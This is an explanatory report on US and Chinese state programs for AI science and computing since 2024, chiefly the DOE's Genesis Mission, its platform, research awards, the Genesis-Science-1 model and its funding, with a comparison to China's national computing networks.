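# State-led AI science and computing programs in the United States and China since 2024

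## What counts as state sponsorship of frontier AI?

Since 2024 the governments of the United States and China have each built large programs that supply computing power, data and money for artificial intelligence (AI). The American program is the Genesis Mission, which President Donald Trump launched by executive order in November 2025 and which the Department of Energy (DOE) carries out through its national laboratories. China has no single equivalent and instead divides the work among national computing networks, state investment funds and public research institutes, under several central agencies and many local governments.

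A government directly sponsors frontier AI when it pays for, owns or commissions the development of the most capable AI models. General support for AI does not count as direct sponsorship.

### Models and the computing behind them

An AI model is essentially a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that a computer uses to turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Developers set these numbers through training, in which a computer processes huge amounts of text, images or other data and adjusts the parameters until the outputs improve. Developers then refine the model for particular tasks, a stage called post-training. Running the finished model for users, called inference, also takes computing power. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that developers now let models use extra computing power on intermediate steps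 before giving a final answer. They credit much of the recent improvement to this technique and to other work after initial training, though more computing in the initial training still helps.

General-purpose AI, as the same paper defines it, can perform a wide variety of tasks across different contexts. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of ability at the time. That level rises over time, so a government that pays today for a model as good as the best of two years ago has not paid for a frontier model.

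"Compute" is the computing power used to train and run AI models. Most of it comes from accelerators, chips built for AI calculations, such as Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) or Huawei's Ascend. The largest AI supercomputer identified in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) as of March 2025 was Colossus, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI. It had 200,000 accelerators and about $7 billion worth of hardware, and it drew as much power as 250,000 households. Hardware costs for the leading systems had roughly doubled every year since 2019. A state that wanted its own frontier model would have to spend on this scale or rent computing power from someone who had.

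### Exaflops and numerical precision

One exaflops (EFLOPS) is a computing speed of a billion billion calculations per second. The *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (2023), a Chinese government plan translated by Georgetown University's research center CSET, equates that with about 500,000 ordinary server processors or two million laptops.

A figure in exaflops means little without the numerical precision, the number of binary digits (bits) the computer uses for each number. With fewer bits per number, the same chip can do more calculations per second. Scientific simulations traditionally use 64 bits. AI training can use less precise numbers, and between 2019 and 2025 it moved from 32 bits to 16 and partly to 8, as Pilz and colleagues note. DOE's Aurora supercomputer in Illinois scored 1.012 exaflops in the standard 64-bit test and 11.6 in a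 test that allows mixed precision, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2024), the November edition of a twice-yearly supercomputer ranking.

Chinese statistics show how badly this can mislead. The official measure is intelligent computing capacity, meaning computing power for AI. The Henan government's *China's intelligent computing power to grow over 40% in 2025* (2025) gives 90 EFLOPS for the end of 2024 and 788 for June 2025, and treats the difference as growth. But the 90 is 32 percent of a national total of 280 EFLOPS, which the National Data Administration's *数字中国发展报告（2024年）* (2025) states at 32-bit precision. The 788 is almost certainly a 16-bit figure, because a news agency text in the National Bureau of Statistics' *赋能千行百业 开启未来新篇* (2026) gives 2,185 EFLOPS at 16 bits for June 2026, up 177 percent in a year, which implies about 788 for June 2025.

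The journalist Gu reported that the market research firm IDC and the server maker Inspur had put 2024 capacity at 725.3 EFLOPS. If they also measured capacity at 16-bit precision, it actually grew by less than 10% in those six months, rather than almost ninefold.

National totals also don't show how the chips are distributed. Training a large base model takes a cluster of around 10,000 high-end accelerators, according to *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告 (2025 年)* (2025) from CAICT, a research institute under China's industry ministry. Training a small model, or running an existing one, takes a center with about 0.1 exaflops. A hundred such centers add up to a large total, but no developer could easily train a frontier model on them.

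### AI for science

Much of what governments fund as AI is meant for research. A scientific foundation model is a large AI model trained on scientific data and then adapted to many research tasks, in fields such as materials or biology. Its developers judge it by whether its predictions hold up in experiments. Developers of frontier models want a broader range of abilities, including tasks that a scientific model doesn't need to do, such as writing contracts or repairing software. They train their models on text and code from every field and sell them to the general public.

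The American program is on the scientific side of this line, at least as Trump ordered it. The White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) directs DOE to build a platform with "domain-specific foundation models" and AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) to test hypotheses and automate research. The priority fields include fusion, biotechnology, critical materials and semiconductors. The platform's required components do not include general-purpose frontier models.

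The line between scientific and general-purpose models is less clear in practice. Scientists use general-purpose models in their research, and both kinds train on the same accelerators. Trump's order also calls for computers that can support large-scale model training, without restricting the kind of model. Buying a supercomputer is therefore weak evidence of state sponsorship of frontier AI until its owner decides what to train on it.

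### Five forms of state support

Governments support AI in five ways, in rough order of how close they come to the model itself:

1. Easing rules and supplying land or power. The Chinese city of Jiujiang, for example, is seeking cheaper electricity and direct connections to green power for its data centers, as the journalists Zhang and Xu report.
2. Subsidising or buying AI. China's industry ministry invited companies and research institutes in 2025 to apply for subsidies to develop 22 computing technologies, which CSET's *Computing Power Infrastructure Enhancement Challenge Campaign* (2025) lists in translation.
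3. Providing shared computing and data. In May 2024 two US agencies awarded 35 research projects time on advanced computers, an award that the Department of Energy's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects* (2024) describes.
4. Taking ownership stakes. Jiujiang has a guidance fund of 2 billion yuan, a state investment fund of the kind that buys into companies and draws in other capital. It has already paid out more than half, mainly for power and computing infrastructure.
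5. Commissioning or running frontier training. A national laboratory that trained a frontier model on its own supercomputer would be an example. So would a company that trained one under a government contract.

The fifth form is direct sponsorship by definition. Ownership stakes count only if the company develops frontier models, because a state that owns part of a chipmaker or a data center is supporting AI in general. The first three forms do not count, however much money is involved.

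Procurement and shared computing can be borderline cases. A ministry that subscribes to a finished chatbot is only a customer, but if its contract pays for training a new frontier model, the arrangement is the fifth form of sponsorship, even if it is labeled procurement. An agency is running a public facility when it gives hundreds of research groups a few weeks each on a supercomputer, but it becomes a sponsor if it reserves the whole machine for a single frontier developer.

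State sponsorship is harder to identify in China, where the biggest telecom operators are state-owned. Telecom operators have built clusters of up to 10,000 GPUs at a government-designated data center hub in Gansu province, large enough for models with a trillion parameters, according to the Digital China Summit (2025). Renting such a cluster to a private developer at the market price is ordinary business, but renting it far below cost for a frontier training run would be hard to distinguish from paying for the run.

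Government spending totals are a poor guide to whether a state is sponsoring frontier AI. El Capitan, the supercomputer at DOE's Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, has 22 percent of the performance of Colossus, according to Pilz and colleagues. They also found that the largest company systems had about ten times the performance that the largest training runs needed. These rough figures suggest that El Capitan was big enough for a frontier training run, although performance on paper does not guarantee that a machine suits the work. But DOE bought it for its nuclear weapons program, so owning one of the most powerful computers in the world did not in itself make the US government a sponsor of a frontier model.

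The distinction also affects who makes the decisions. When a government pays for networks, power or chips, companies still choose what to train, keep the parameters and bear the loss if the model fails. A government that commissions the model can claim those choices for itself, including whether to release the model and whether the armed forces get it first. A government can also have control without sponsorship, since it can restrict a model it never paid for. A large AI budget therefore often doesn't mean that the state is running a frontier project, and observers could overlook a fairly small contract that gives the government control.

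### The government bodies

DOE's laboratories grew out of the Manhattan Project, the wartime atomic bomb program. The department oversees 17 of them, including Oak Ridge and Los Alamos (Broadband Breakfast, *Trump Signs Order Launching 'Project Genesis' to Accelerate AI Science and Research*). The government owns most of the laboratories and hires contractors to run them. The Genesis order makes Energy Secretary Chris Wright responsible for carrying out the program and operating its computing platform.

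Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser and director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, provides general leadership, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Trump launches Genesis AI science drive*. He coordinates the other participating agencies. DOE has the machines and the staff. The National Science Foundation (NSF) funds research at universities and leads the main federal program for lending them AI computing.

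In China the senior body is the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), which The Star's *China launches new data agency* (2023) describes as the country's top economic planner. The NDRC manages the National Data Administration, which opened in October 2023 with the rank of a vice-ministry. Lingua Sinica's *National Data Administration of China* lists coordinating digital infrastructure and promoting data markets among the agency's duties. The South China Morning Post's *China’s new data agency plans fast track to powerful national computing network* reported that the agency promised at its first work conference to connect regional computing centers.

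China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) issued the 2023 computing plan with five other bodies, including the central bank and the agency that supervises centrally owned state enterprises. The plan set yearly targets for total computing capacity and for the share that serves AI.

State-owned telecom carriers and local governments do much of the building. The carriers lay the networks between data centers and run their own large clusters. Local governments write plans to suit local conditions, offer subsidies and set up funds, and many have put money into computing centers. CAICT found that customers use some of China's AI computing centers much more heavily than others, and it singled out those led by local governments or state-capital platforms as not yet delivering their full value.

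China's 2023 plan calls for "social capital" to flow into computing. The translator's note in CSET's version explains that the term covers any funding from outside the government budget, including investment by state-owned companies and state-run banks. A data center built without budget money can therefore still belong largely to the state. Because the American categories of public and private do not carry over neatly, the investor's identity is a better guide to state sponsorship than the term used for the funding.

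### The position at the end of 2024

DOE owned the three fastest supercomputers in the November 2024 TOP500 ranking, the only ones on the list above one exaflops at 64-bit precision. El Capitan reached 1.742 exaflops, Frontier at Oak Ridge reached 1.353, and Aurora was third. But the ranking depends on voluntary submissions, and xAI's Colossus was not in the top ten. Pilz and colleagues, who also searched for company systems, found that companies' share of AI supercomputing rose from about 40 percent in 2019 to 80 percent in 2025. Their data cover only 10 to 20 percent of the world's capacity and probably miss more company machines than government ones, so the true shift may be larger.

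NSF launched the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource in January 2024 as a pilot for university researchers, with 12 other federal agencies and more than 25 outside contributors, according to NSF's *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators*. The pilot was small. FedScoop's *NSF, Energy announce first 35 projects to access National AI Research Resource* reports that reviewers had approved 50 projects by the time of the first awards, but there was not enough computing for all of them. Frontier companies were helping the government's researchers, since Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies donated resources and the pilot offered access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

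China had built more of a national system. Its total computing capacity of 280 EFLOPS at 32 bits exceeded the 2023 plan's target of 260 for the year, and the AI share was 32 percent, against a target of 30. Eight regional hubs held 175 of the 280 EFLOPS, according to Huanqiu's *《全国数据资源调查报告(2024年)》正式发布*. This concentration resulted from the East Data, West Computing initiative, which has steered data centers toward the hubs since 2022. State funds had also been buying stakes in Chinese chipmakers for a decade.

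The models came mostly from private companies in both countries. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025 Policy Highlights* (2025) attributes nearly 90 percent of the world's notable AI models in 2024 to industry. "Notable" is a wider category than "frontier", but frontier training costs so much that the public share of frontier models is unlikely to have been higher. American institutions produced 40 of the notable models and Chinese institutions 15, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index 2025 State of AI in 10 Charts* (2025), and the best Chinese models had almost caught up with the American ones on major tests. In its report for 2024, China's National Data Administration praised private companies for training high-performing models at low cost, through better algorithms and engineering, and for publishing the parameters.

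## What does the Genesis Mission set out to build, and what had it done after a year?

The Genesis Mission aims to connect DOE's supercomputers, scientific data and laboratories into one system in which AI helps plan, run and interpret research. By its first anniversary, in November 2026, DOE had selected 297 research projects and demonstrated parts of the system. Most of the projects were only a few months old, and DOE had more plans than scientific results to report. The part of the program closest to frontier AI is Genesis-Science-1, a large language model that a private company agreed to train with help from DOE's scientists.

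### The executive order

Trump signed Executive Order 14363 on November 24, 2025. The order lets Energy Secretary Wright delegate daily management of the Genesis Mission to a senior political appointee. At the launch, the Department of Energy announced that Wright had chosen Darío Gil, its under secretary for science and a former senior executive at IBM Research.

Most of the order concerns the American Science and Security Platform, the mission's shared infrastructure. Under the text that the White House released, the platform has six parts:

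1. Supercomputers at the national laboratories and secure cloud computing, able to handle large-scale model training, simulation and inference.
2. AI frameworks, including agents that explore possible designs, evaluate the outcomes of experiments and automate routine steps.
3. Computational tools for prediction, simulation and design.
4. Foundation models for particular scientific fields.
5. Secure access to datasets, whether government, open or company-owned, and to synthetic data that DOE's computers generate.
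6. Tools for experiments and manufacturing that AI can assist or run on its own.

DOE already had much of this in 2025, since its laboratories owned the supercomputers and had collected data for decades. Making the pieces work together was harder. Gina Tourassi, who heads computing at Oak Ridge, said in FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* (2026) that even a single login for all partners was both a technical and an administrative problem. Her team had worked on the login for several months.

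The order also set a series of deadlines for Wright:

| Time after signing | Date | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days | January 23, 2026 | Submit a list of at least 20 national science and technology challenges |
| 90 days | February 22, 2026 | Identify the computing, storage and networks available from government and industry |
| 120 days | March 24, 2026 | Identify the first datasets and models, and plan how to add more data securely |
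| 240 days | July 22, 2026 | Review robotic laboratories and factories that AI could direct |
| 270 days | August 21, 2026 | Seek to demonstrate an "initial operating capability" for at least one challenge |
| 1 year | November 24, 2026 | Report to the president, and again every year after that |

DOE could meet most of these deadlines with a list, a plan or a review. Only the 270-day deadline called for working technology. Even then, Wright only had to "seek to demonstrate" the capability for a single challenge, to the extent that Congress had provided money.

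The annual report must cover the platform's status, its users, its partnerships with companies and any "measurable scientific advances". It goes to the president through the science adviser and the budget director, and the order does not require DOE to publish it.

### Rules on security, data and intellectual property

The order leaves most of the detailed rules to DOE. The platform must meet federal standards for classified information, supply chains and cybersecurity. Wright must vet users and apply the same strict conditions, including export controls, to all outside partners who want to use the data, models or computers.

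DOE had teams test the security of early versions by simulating AI-driven cyberattacks, then improve the defenses based on what they learned, according to Gil in FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year* (2026).

The order requires Wright to write "clear policies" on intellectual property, covering ownership, licensing, trade secrets and commercialization, including for inventions that come out of AI-directed experiments. But it doesn't settle who owns such inventions or set a deadline for the policies. If a university's data and a laboratory's computer improve a company's model, all three could have a claim to the result. Genesis-Science-1 offers one possible answer, at least for data, by letting contributors keep ownership of what they share and set the terms of its use.

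Faster research can also be dangerous. Work in biotechnology, for example, can be "dual-use", meaning that the same knowledge can help cure a disease or cause one. LawAI, a research institute for law and AI, saw the order as a chance to modernize oversight of dual-use research, which AI, large datasets and automated laboratories are speeding up.

### How the closed loop works

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on the order calls the platform a "closed-loop AI experimentation platform". In a closed loop, the results of each experiment go back into the AI model, which then helps choose the next experiment.

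One of the projects DOE selected in October 2026 is a digital twin of SPARC, an experimental fusion machine owned by the company Commonwealth Fusion Systems. A digital twin is a computer model that engineers keep updating with measurements from the machine it represents. SPARC is a tokamak, a ring-shaped chamber in which magnetic fields confine a gas, or plasma, so hot that atomic nuclei fuse and release energy.

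In the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026), the project gets one sentence, which gives its purpose as simulating and optimizing the machine's operation. A closed loop for such a machine would generally work like this:

1. **Data.** Engineers collect measurements from earlier tokamaks, such as temperatures, densities and magnetic fields, and add the output of detailed physics simulations.
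2. **Scientific foundation model.** They train a model on these data to predict how the plasma will behave at given settings of the magnets and heating. The model is less exact than a full simulation but much faster.
3. **AI agent.** An agent uses the model to search through many possible settings. It might look for those that produce more fusion power without a disruption, a sudden loss of the plasma that can damage the machine.
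4. **Simulation.** The agent runs the most promising settings through the slower, detailed simulation, which catches some of the fast model's mistakes.
5. **Experiment.** Physicists review the remaining proposals and try some of them on the real machine.
6. **New data.** The engineers compare the measurements with the predictions and retrain the model where it was wrong.

The first rounds are the riskiest because a model trained on older tokamaks has to make predictions for conditions it has no data about. SPARC's designers want the plasma to release more fusion energy than the heating system puts in, which the older machines never achieved. Real experiments correct the model, but each one takes time on an expensive machine. In chemistry or materials science, a robot can often do the experiments, so the loop can run day and night with little human help.

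The idea that AI, simulation, experiment and validation could continuously inform one another is older than the Genesis Mission. During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers used AI and simulation to speed up the development and testing of possible antibodies. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Big Ideas Lab explores how the Genesis Mission aims to accelerate scientific discovery* reports that the work gave Rob Neely, who heads weapons simulation and computing at the lab, a glimpse of this approach.

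DOE's nuclear weapons agency, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), has completed most of one such loop. NNSA (2026) announced in June that its laboratories had used AI and two supercomputers, Venado and El Capitan, to design a test vehicle called Aires Tide, and had built it with 3D printing. In May, scientists dropped it twice from 32,000 feet over an Army test range in Utah. They plan to use the flight data to improve later systems designed the same way.

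### The parts of the platform

The Department of Energy (DOE) has divided the platform among several teams and services. The American Science Cloud stores AI models and scientific data and distributes them to researchers. DOE describes it as the cornerstone of the platform's infrastructure in *Energy Department Advances Investments in AI for Science*. Its main job is to make data "AI-ready". Laboratory data are often in old or incompatible formats, and a model can't learn much from measurements if nobody recorded which instrument produced them. The order therefore calls for digitizing and standardizing the data and tracking where they came from.

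The Transformational AI Models Consortium, or ModCon, provides tools and services for building scientific models. The Department of Energy wants it to help research teams work faster and get reproducible results. A separate models team, with experts from all 17 laboratories, is developing a shared library of models and agents. The department says this team also creates benchmarks to test how robust, safe and scientifically valid each model is, and whether it works beyond the cases it was trained on.

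Researchers use commercial models through the Model Access Gateway. They choose a model, generate an access key for their software, and start work without a separate purchase. They can also use simulation agents and laboratory datasets, and connect their own tools through open standards.

Companies, universities and nonprofits take part through the Genesis Mission Consortium, which the Department of Energy (DOE) launched in February 2026. DOE's *Energy Department Launches Genesis Mission Consortium to Accelerate AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (2026) presents it as a public-private partnership. DOE's March slides (2026) list its working groups, which cover building and validating models, data standards, computing, and robotics. The consortium also gives members a single point of access to one another's resources.

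The order also calls for fellowships and internships, and DOE announced a graduate fellowship on October 8. It offers research experience at the national laboratories and with companies. DOE's *Energy Department Launches Genesis Mission Graduate Fellowship to Advance American Scientific Leadership* (2026) says it also includes "dual-competency training", presumably in AI and a scientific field.

### The national challenges and the first projects

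The national challenges are meant to focus the mission on specific problems. They must span the order's priority fields, from advanced manufacturing to quantum information science. DOE published the first 26 challenges on February 12, 2026 (Zhang, 2026, *DOE Prepares Scientific Challenges for Genesis Mission*). By November there were 33, and 20 federal agencies were taking part.

In March the Department of Energy (DOE) invited research teams to apply for $293 million in funding. The call covered 21 of the challenges and drew more than 5,000 submissions in six weeks, twice as many as any previous comparable DOE call, according to the department's anniversary *FACT SHEET* (2026).

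The Department of Energy announced the first 278 projects on July 22. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits four. Companies outnumber universities 157 to 142 among the 342 institutions involved, according to the department's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). The department cautioned that selection only opens negotiations and does not commit it to pay.

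Most of the July projects are in Phase I, which supports small teams. Phase II supports larger teams for longer. The largest July award, $60 million over three years, is for speeding up the design, licensing, construction and operation of nuclear plants. The recipient is evidently Prometheus, a group of 32 partners under Idaho National Laboratory. Penn State, one of the partners, describes Prometheus as the first Phase II award.

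On October 8 DOE added 12 Phase II awards, worth $159 million in total, and six more in Phase I. Apart from the SPARC twin, the Phase II projects include:

- A University of California San Diego project to enlarge a database of RNA structures fivefold, as training data for models that could help to engineer hardier crops.
- An MIT project to speed up calculations in particle physics.
- A system of several AI agents for mapping and managing underground reservoirs for geothermal energy, led by the University of California Irvine.
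- A University of Illinois project to design better ways of extracting rare-earth elements.
- Fermilab's project to design microchips that can survive radiation and extreme cold.
- A shared platform for running particle accelerators automatically, led by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory.

DOE puts the first-year total at 297 projects across 369 institutions. The July and October announcements add up to 296, so DOE must have added one project separately or changed the list in between. The awards appear to have exceeded the original budget, because FedScoop had already reported $250 million in allocations in July.

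### The August 2026 deadline

DOE showed the platform in public on July 22, a month before the deadline for an initial operating capability. Gil had promised a "minimum viable product" (the simplest usable version) in February. The audience at DOE's summit in Washington saw a prerecorded video, after several delays and false starts.

Brian Spears, the mission's technical director, told the audience, "We have a platform with a capital 'P' here today." The video showed the single login, the Model Access Gateway and how researchers could combine agents, data and tools into one workflow. FedScoop reported that some attendees were slightly disappointed that the demonstration was not live, while others were glad to see anything of it.

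The laboratory directors' comments suggest that few people were using the platform yet. Jens Dilling, who runs Jefferson Lab in Virginia, was impressed, but he was seeing it for the first time even though his staff had built some of the components. Johney Green of Savannah River National Laboratory looked forward to using it "as it emerges". The 278 winning teams were still waiting for access.

The other candidate is Aires Tide, which NNSA called "the first tangible demonstration of the platform". It was a physical object that flew, developed through a combination of AI, simulation and testing. But the weapons laboratories built it with supercomputers and staff they already had, so it provides little evidence about whether outside researchers can use a shared national system.

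DOE could reasonably claim to have met the deadline, since the order required so little. It had shown that its laboratories could get from an AI-assisted design to a flight test, and what shared access would look like. But in neither demonstration did an outside team use the whole platform, from data to experiment and back, which would have better tested what Trump had ordered.

### Results and announcements

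DOE's figures for the first year mostly measure activity. The numbers of projects, institutions and applications show how much interest the mission attracted, and bringing the Lux supercomputer online at Oak Ridge gave researchers more computing power. It will take longer to find out whether these inputs lead to discoveries, since even the first teams had been at work for only four months by the anniversary.

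Many of the more impressive numbers are targets. GridFM 2.0, a project under Brookhaven National Laboratory, is meant to simulate up to a billion electric grid scenarios in 24 hours. That would help with planning, but the number of scenarios doesn't show whether utilities would build a better grid because of them. Gil praised the Phase II teams in October for having "already demonstrated what is possible", but DOE described their projects by what they will do.

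Aires Tide is the clearest example of a reported result. NNSA says the vehicle was 15 times cheaper and seven times faster to develop than with traditional manufacturing. The comparison is hard to interpret because NNSA didn't identify the conventional vehicle or give its cost in its announcement. 3D printing can save a lot of time and money without AI, and a proof of concept avoids much of the testing that a finished weapon system needs. The vehicle flew in tests, but those tests don't show how much of the saving came from AI. Aires Tide is also an engineering result rather than a scientific discovery.

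### How to measure a doubling of productivity

DOE's best-known goal for the Genesis Mission is to double the productivity and impact of US science and engineering in ten years. McKenzie (2025) traced this goal to a DOE press release from the day of the launch. The order itself has no such target and mentions only multiplying the return on public research spending.

Gil later explained it in terms of money. In Axios' *What's next for the Genesis Mission* (2026), he spoke of doubling the productivity and impact of spending on research and development. In its simplest form, that is a ratio:

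research productivity = value of research results ÷ research spending

The ratio would have to grow by about 7.2 percent a year to double in ten years. The value of the results is harder to measure than spending, which is fairly easy to measure, at least for government programs.

Research productivity would be better measured by fixing a task in advance and tracking the resources needed to complete it than by counting papers. For SPARC, the measure could be the number of experiments needed to reach a given fusion output. For Prometheus, it could be the time and money needed to license a given type of reactor under the same safety standard. Such measures are hard to combine into one national figure, but they would show where AI helps. Counting papers would be the easiest method but probably the worst, because AI makes papers easier to write and the number could double without any increase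 in knowledge. Citation counts have a similar problem, since more papers also produce more citations.

DOE would also need to know what would have happened without the mission. Scientists were adopting AI before 2025 and would have continued anyway. With thousands of applications for a few hundred awards, DOE could compare the winners with teams that narrowly missed out. That would measure the combined effect of the money and the platform. To separate the two, DOE could give funded teams access to the platform in random order and compare the teams that have it with those still waiting.

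In Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery* (2026), Gil predicted that research would speed up a hundredfold. AI can make some steps that much faster, but the slow steps then take up most of the time. If AI makes half of a project's work a hundred times faster and the other half takes as long as before, the whole project is only about twice as fast. That would still meet DOE's goal, but further gains would depend on speeding up experiments, construction and safety reviews.

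Gil's other targets are easier to check. He wants error-resistant quantum computers by 2028, commercially viable fusion plants in the 2030s, and 100,000 trained scientists and engineers within the next decade. Reaching these targets would be a major achievement, but the mission could not take all the credit because companies and other countries are working toward some of the same goals.

### What DOE means by "Super Intelligence"

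In the fall of 2026, DOE began writing "Super Intelligence", or SI, where it had previously written "AI". AI researchers generally use "superintelligence" to mean a system that far surpasses the best humans at almost every intellectual task. A government program to build such a system would be among the most direct forms of sponsorship of frontier AI.

DOE seems to mean something much more ordinary by "Super Intelligence". Its July announcement of the first 278 projects used the term "AI" throughout, and its October announcement included the same projects in a portfolio for "Super Intelligence for science". Several October projects still have "AI" in their titles but "SI" in DOE's descriptions. The SPARC project, for example, is officially an "AI-enabled digital twin". The anniversary fact sheet credits the 2025 order with harnessing Super Intelligence, a term that does not appear in the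 order.

The Department of Energy (DOE) now applies the label "SI" to almost everything. It has an "SI supercomputer" and wants an "SI-ready" workforce, and DOE's *The Genesis Mission Platform* calls the platform an "SI-driven discovery system". The projects kept the same aims, so the new term is best read as DOE's name for AI in research. It may reflect greater ambitions, but it is not evidence that DOE is training a superintelligent model.

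### Does any project train a frontier model?

The research awards don't look like frontier projects. Their subjects are narrow, such as enzymes or particle accelerators, and the 12 Phase II awards in October average about $13 million each, while the hardware alone for xAI's Colossus was worth about $7 billion. The dollar figures understate the support because the awards come with computing time. Still, none of the Phase II projects described above needs its own general-purpose model, and researchers who want to use one can access a company's through the Model Access Gateway.

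On July 22, DOE and the American company Arcee AI announced Genesis-Science-1, an open-weight model, meaning that anyone will be able to download its parameters. It will have on the order of a trillion parameters, compared with 400 billion in Arcee's previous largest model, Trinity Large. In *Genesis-Science-1* (2026), Arcee AI promised to release the model before the end of 2026.

Arcee secured the computing power and does the training. DOE's scientists choose the problems, supply data and judge whether the model's work is sound. The Department of Energy (2026) also invited universities, companies and other laboratories to contribute, with a first deadline of August 14. It asked for scientific text and code for the earlier stages of training, and worked examples, tests and research software for post-training.

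Much of the training will take place in "scientific workbenches", which recreate the conditions of real research. The Department of Energy's *About Genesis-Science-1* gives the example of a researcher who inherits an old Fortran program, a half-finished simulation and contradictory logs, and must decide what to trust and what to try next. The model will practice on such cases. To succeed, it must carry the work from plan to report, recover when a tool fails and leave a record that another researcher can check. People will still approve decisions about safety, security, publication and the use of computing resources.

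Genesis-Science-1 builds on Arcee's next generation of general language models and will write code and reason in text across many fields, which makes it broader than a model that predicts plasma behavior. It could probably also do plenty of work outside science, and in that sense it is close to a general-purpose model.

It is unclear whether the model will be at the frontier, because the number of parameters is a poor guide to ability. Arcee argues for it mainly on the grounds that it gives users control. A laboratory can keep an open model unchanged for years, adapt it to a specialized field and run it on its own computers without sending sensitive data to a company. Arcee also praises China's open models and calls many closed American systems superb, which suggests that the company does not expect to overtake them all.

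DOE is more than a customer, since it helps decide what Genesis-Science-1 learns and presents it as its own first open-weight model. But Arcee arranged the computing, normally the largest expense, and its engineers do the training. On the scale of five forms of state support, this is mostly the third, shared data and facilities, with some features of a commission. It would become direct sponsorship if DOE paid to train a successor that could compete with the best models of its time.

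## Who pays for the Genesis Mission and who supplies its computers and models?

Federal agencies pay for most Genesis research, mostly from existing budgets. Technology companies supply the general-purpose AI models and are helping to pay for some of the new supercomputers. Both chambers of Congress have rejected DOE's largest request for extra money, $1.2 billion for a new AI and quantum office. As of early December 2026, Congress had not settled the mission's budget for the fiscal year that began in October.

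### The $5 billion in federal commitments

On July 22, 2026, Kratsios announced "more than $5 billion in Federal commitments" to the mission. According to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026), more than 15 agencies will contribute research awards, funding opportunities, datasets and research facilities. The White House did not break down the total by agency or year, or separate new money from existing programs.

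Officials gave some of the numbers at a summit in Washington that day. The American Institute of Physics collected them in a newsletter, AIP's *The Week of July 27, 2026* (2026):

| Agency | Amount | Period | Status in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOE | Over $250 million | Not stated | For the first research awards, from DOE's own budget |
| Defense Department | Over $200 million | Fiscal 2026 | "On track" to commit |
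| Defense Department | Over $1.3 billion | Fiscal 2027 | "On track" to commit |
| NASA | Over $100 million | "Next few years" | Estimate by NASA's administrator |

These amounts total about $1.85 billion. If they all count toward the $5 billion, roughly $3 billion remains unexplained. Some of it presumably comes from the other agencies that Science Societies, an alliance of crop and soil science groups, lists as contributors: the National Institutes of Health, NSF, the Department of Agriculture and the Environmental Protection Agency.

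The Defense Department accounts for about four-fifths of the itemized money, most of it for fiscal 2027, which had not yet begun. One of its main projects is the Digital Biosecurity Forge, a computing environment it is developing with Lawrence Livermore. Skinner reports that the project will get $30 million in fiscal 2026 and a projected $150 million in 2027. That leaves more than $1.1 billion of the 2027 pledge for other work.

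Agencies are also contributing data they already own. NASA holds over 150 petabytes from telescopes and spacecraft, and the Department of Veterans Affairs has health records and genomes from its Million Veteran Program. These data could be very useful for training scientific models, but taxpayers paid for them long ago, and it is unclear whether the White House included a dollar value for them in the total.

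The Department of Energy (DOE) announced its first $320 million for the Genesis Mission in December 2025. The money came from that year's tax and spending law and from other DOE appropriations, according to insideHPC's *DOE Awards $320M for Genesis Mission, AI for Science* (2025). In March, DOE offered research teams roughly $294 million. Most of the combined money came from DOE's regular budget, according to *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission* by the think tank Institute for Progress. This included money for ongoing work in the Office of Science and funds that the laboratories can spend on research of their own choosing.

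The 2025 law provided $265 million in new money, with $150 million for civilian AI for science and $115 million for NNSA. Even if DOE had spent it all on the two rounds, the money would have covered less than half of their combined $614 million. Congress passed the law months before the Genesis Mission existed.

IFP found that DOE largely drew its first 26 national challenges from existing projects at the laboratories. The nuclear energy challenge, for instance, builds on digital twins that Idaho National Laboratory was already developing. This can be a sensible way to start, because the teams have data and experience. But it means a large part of the $5 billion would probably have gone to similar research without the mission, though nobody outside the government can say how much.

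### What Congress has approved

DOE's Office of Science is the main federal funder of the physical sciences and the main source of civilian money for Genesis. Congress gave it $8.25 billion for fiscal 2026, according to the House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy’s Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee puts the figure at $8.4 billion. The difference equals the $150 million that the 2025 law set aside for AI, so the Senate committee may have included that money.

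For fiscal 2027 Trump asked Congress to cut the Office of Science by 13 percent and to create a $1.2 billion budget for a separate Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum. The House bill did roughly the opposite. It would increase the science budget and leave the new office unfunded:

| Program | Fiscal 2026 | Trump's 2027 request | House bill for 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced computing | $1.12 billion | $1.10 billion | $1.18 billion |
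| Basic energy sciences | $2.68 billion | $2.15 billion | $2.78 billion |
| Biological and environmental research | $854 million | $396 million | $800 million |
| Fusion | $806 million | $755 million | $800 million |
| High energy physics | $1.24 billion | $1.12 billion | $1.26 billion |
| Nuclear physics | $866 million | $791 million | $870 million |
| Office of Science, total | $8.25 billion | $7.14 billion | $8.53 billion |
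| Office of AI and Quantum | None | $1.2 billion | None |

The new office's $1.2 billion would mostly support three new AI supercomputers. Zhang (2026), in *DOE Proposes Boosts for Supercomputers, Cuts to Research*, reported that DOE wanted to take this from clean energy money that Congress had approved in 2021 for hydrogen hubs, regional projects to produce and use hydrogen as a fuel. The House committee's staff described the money as reallocated from the Office of Science, but the $1.1 billion cut to science would have been a separate reduction in spending.

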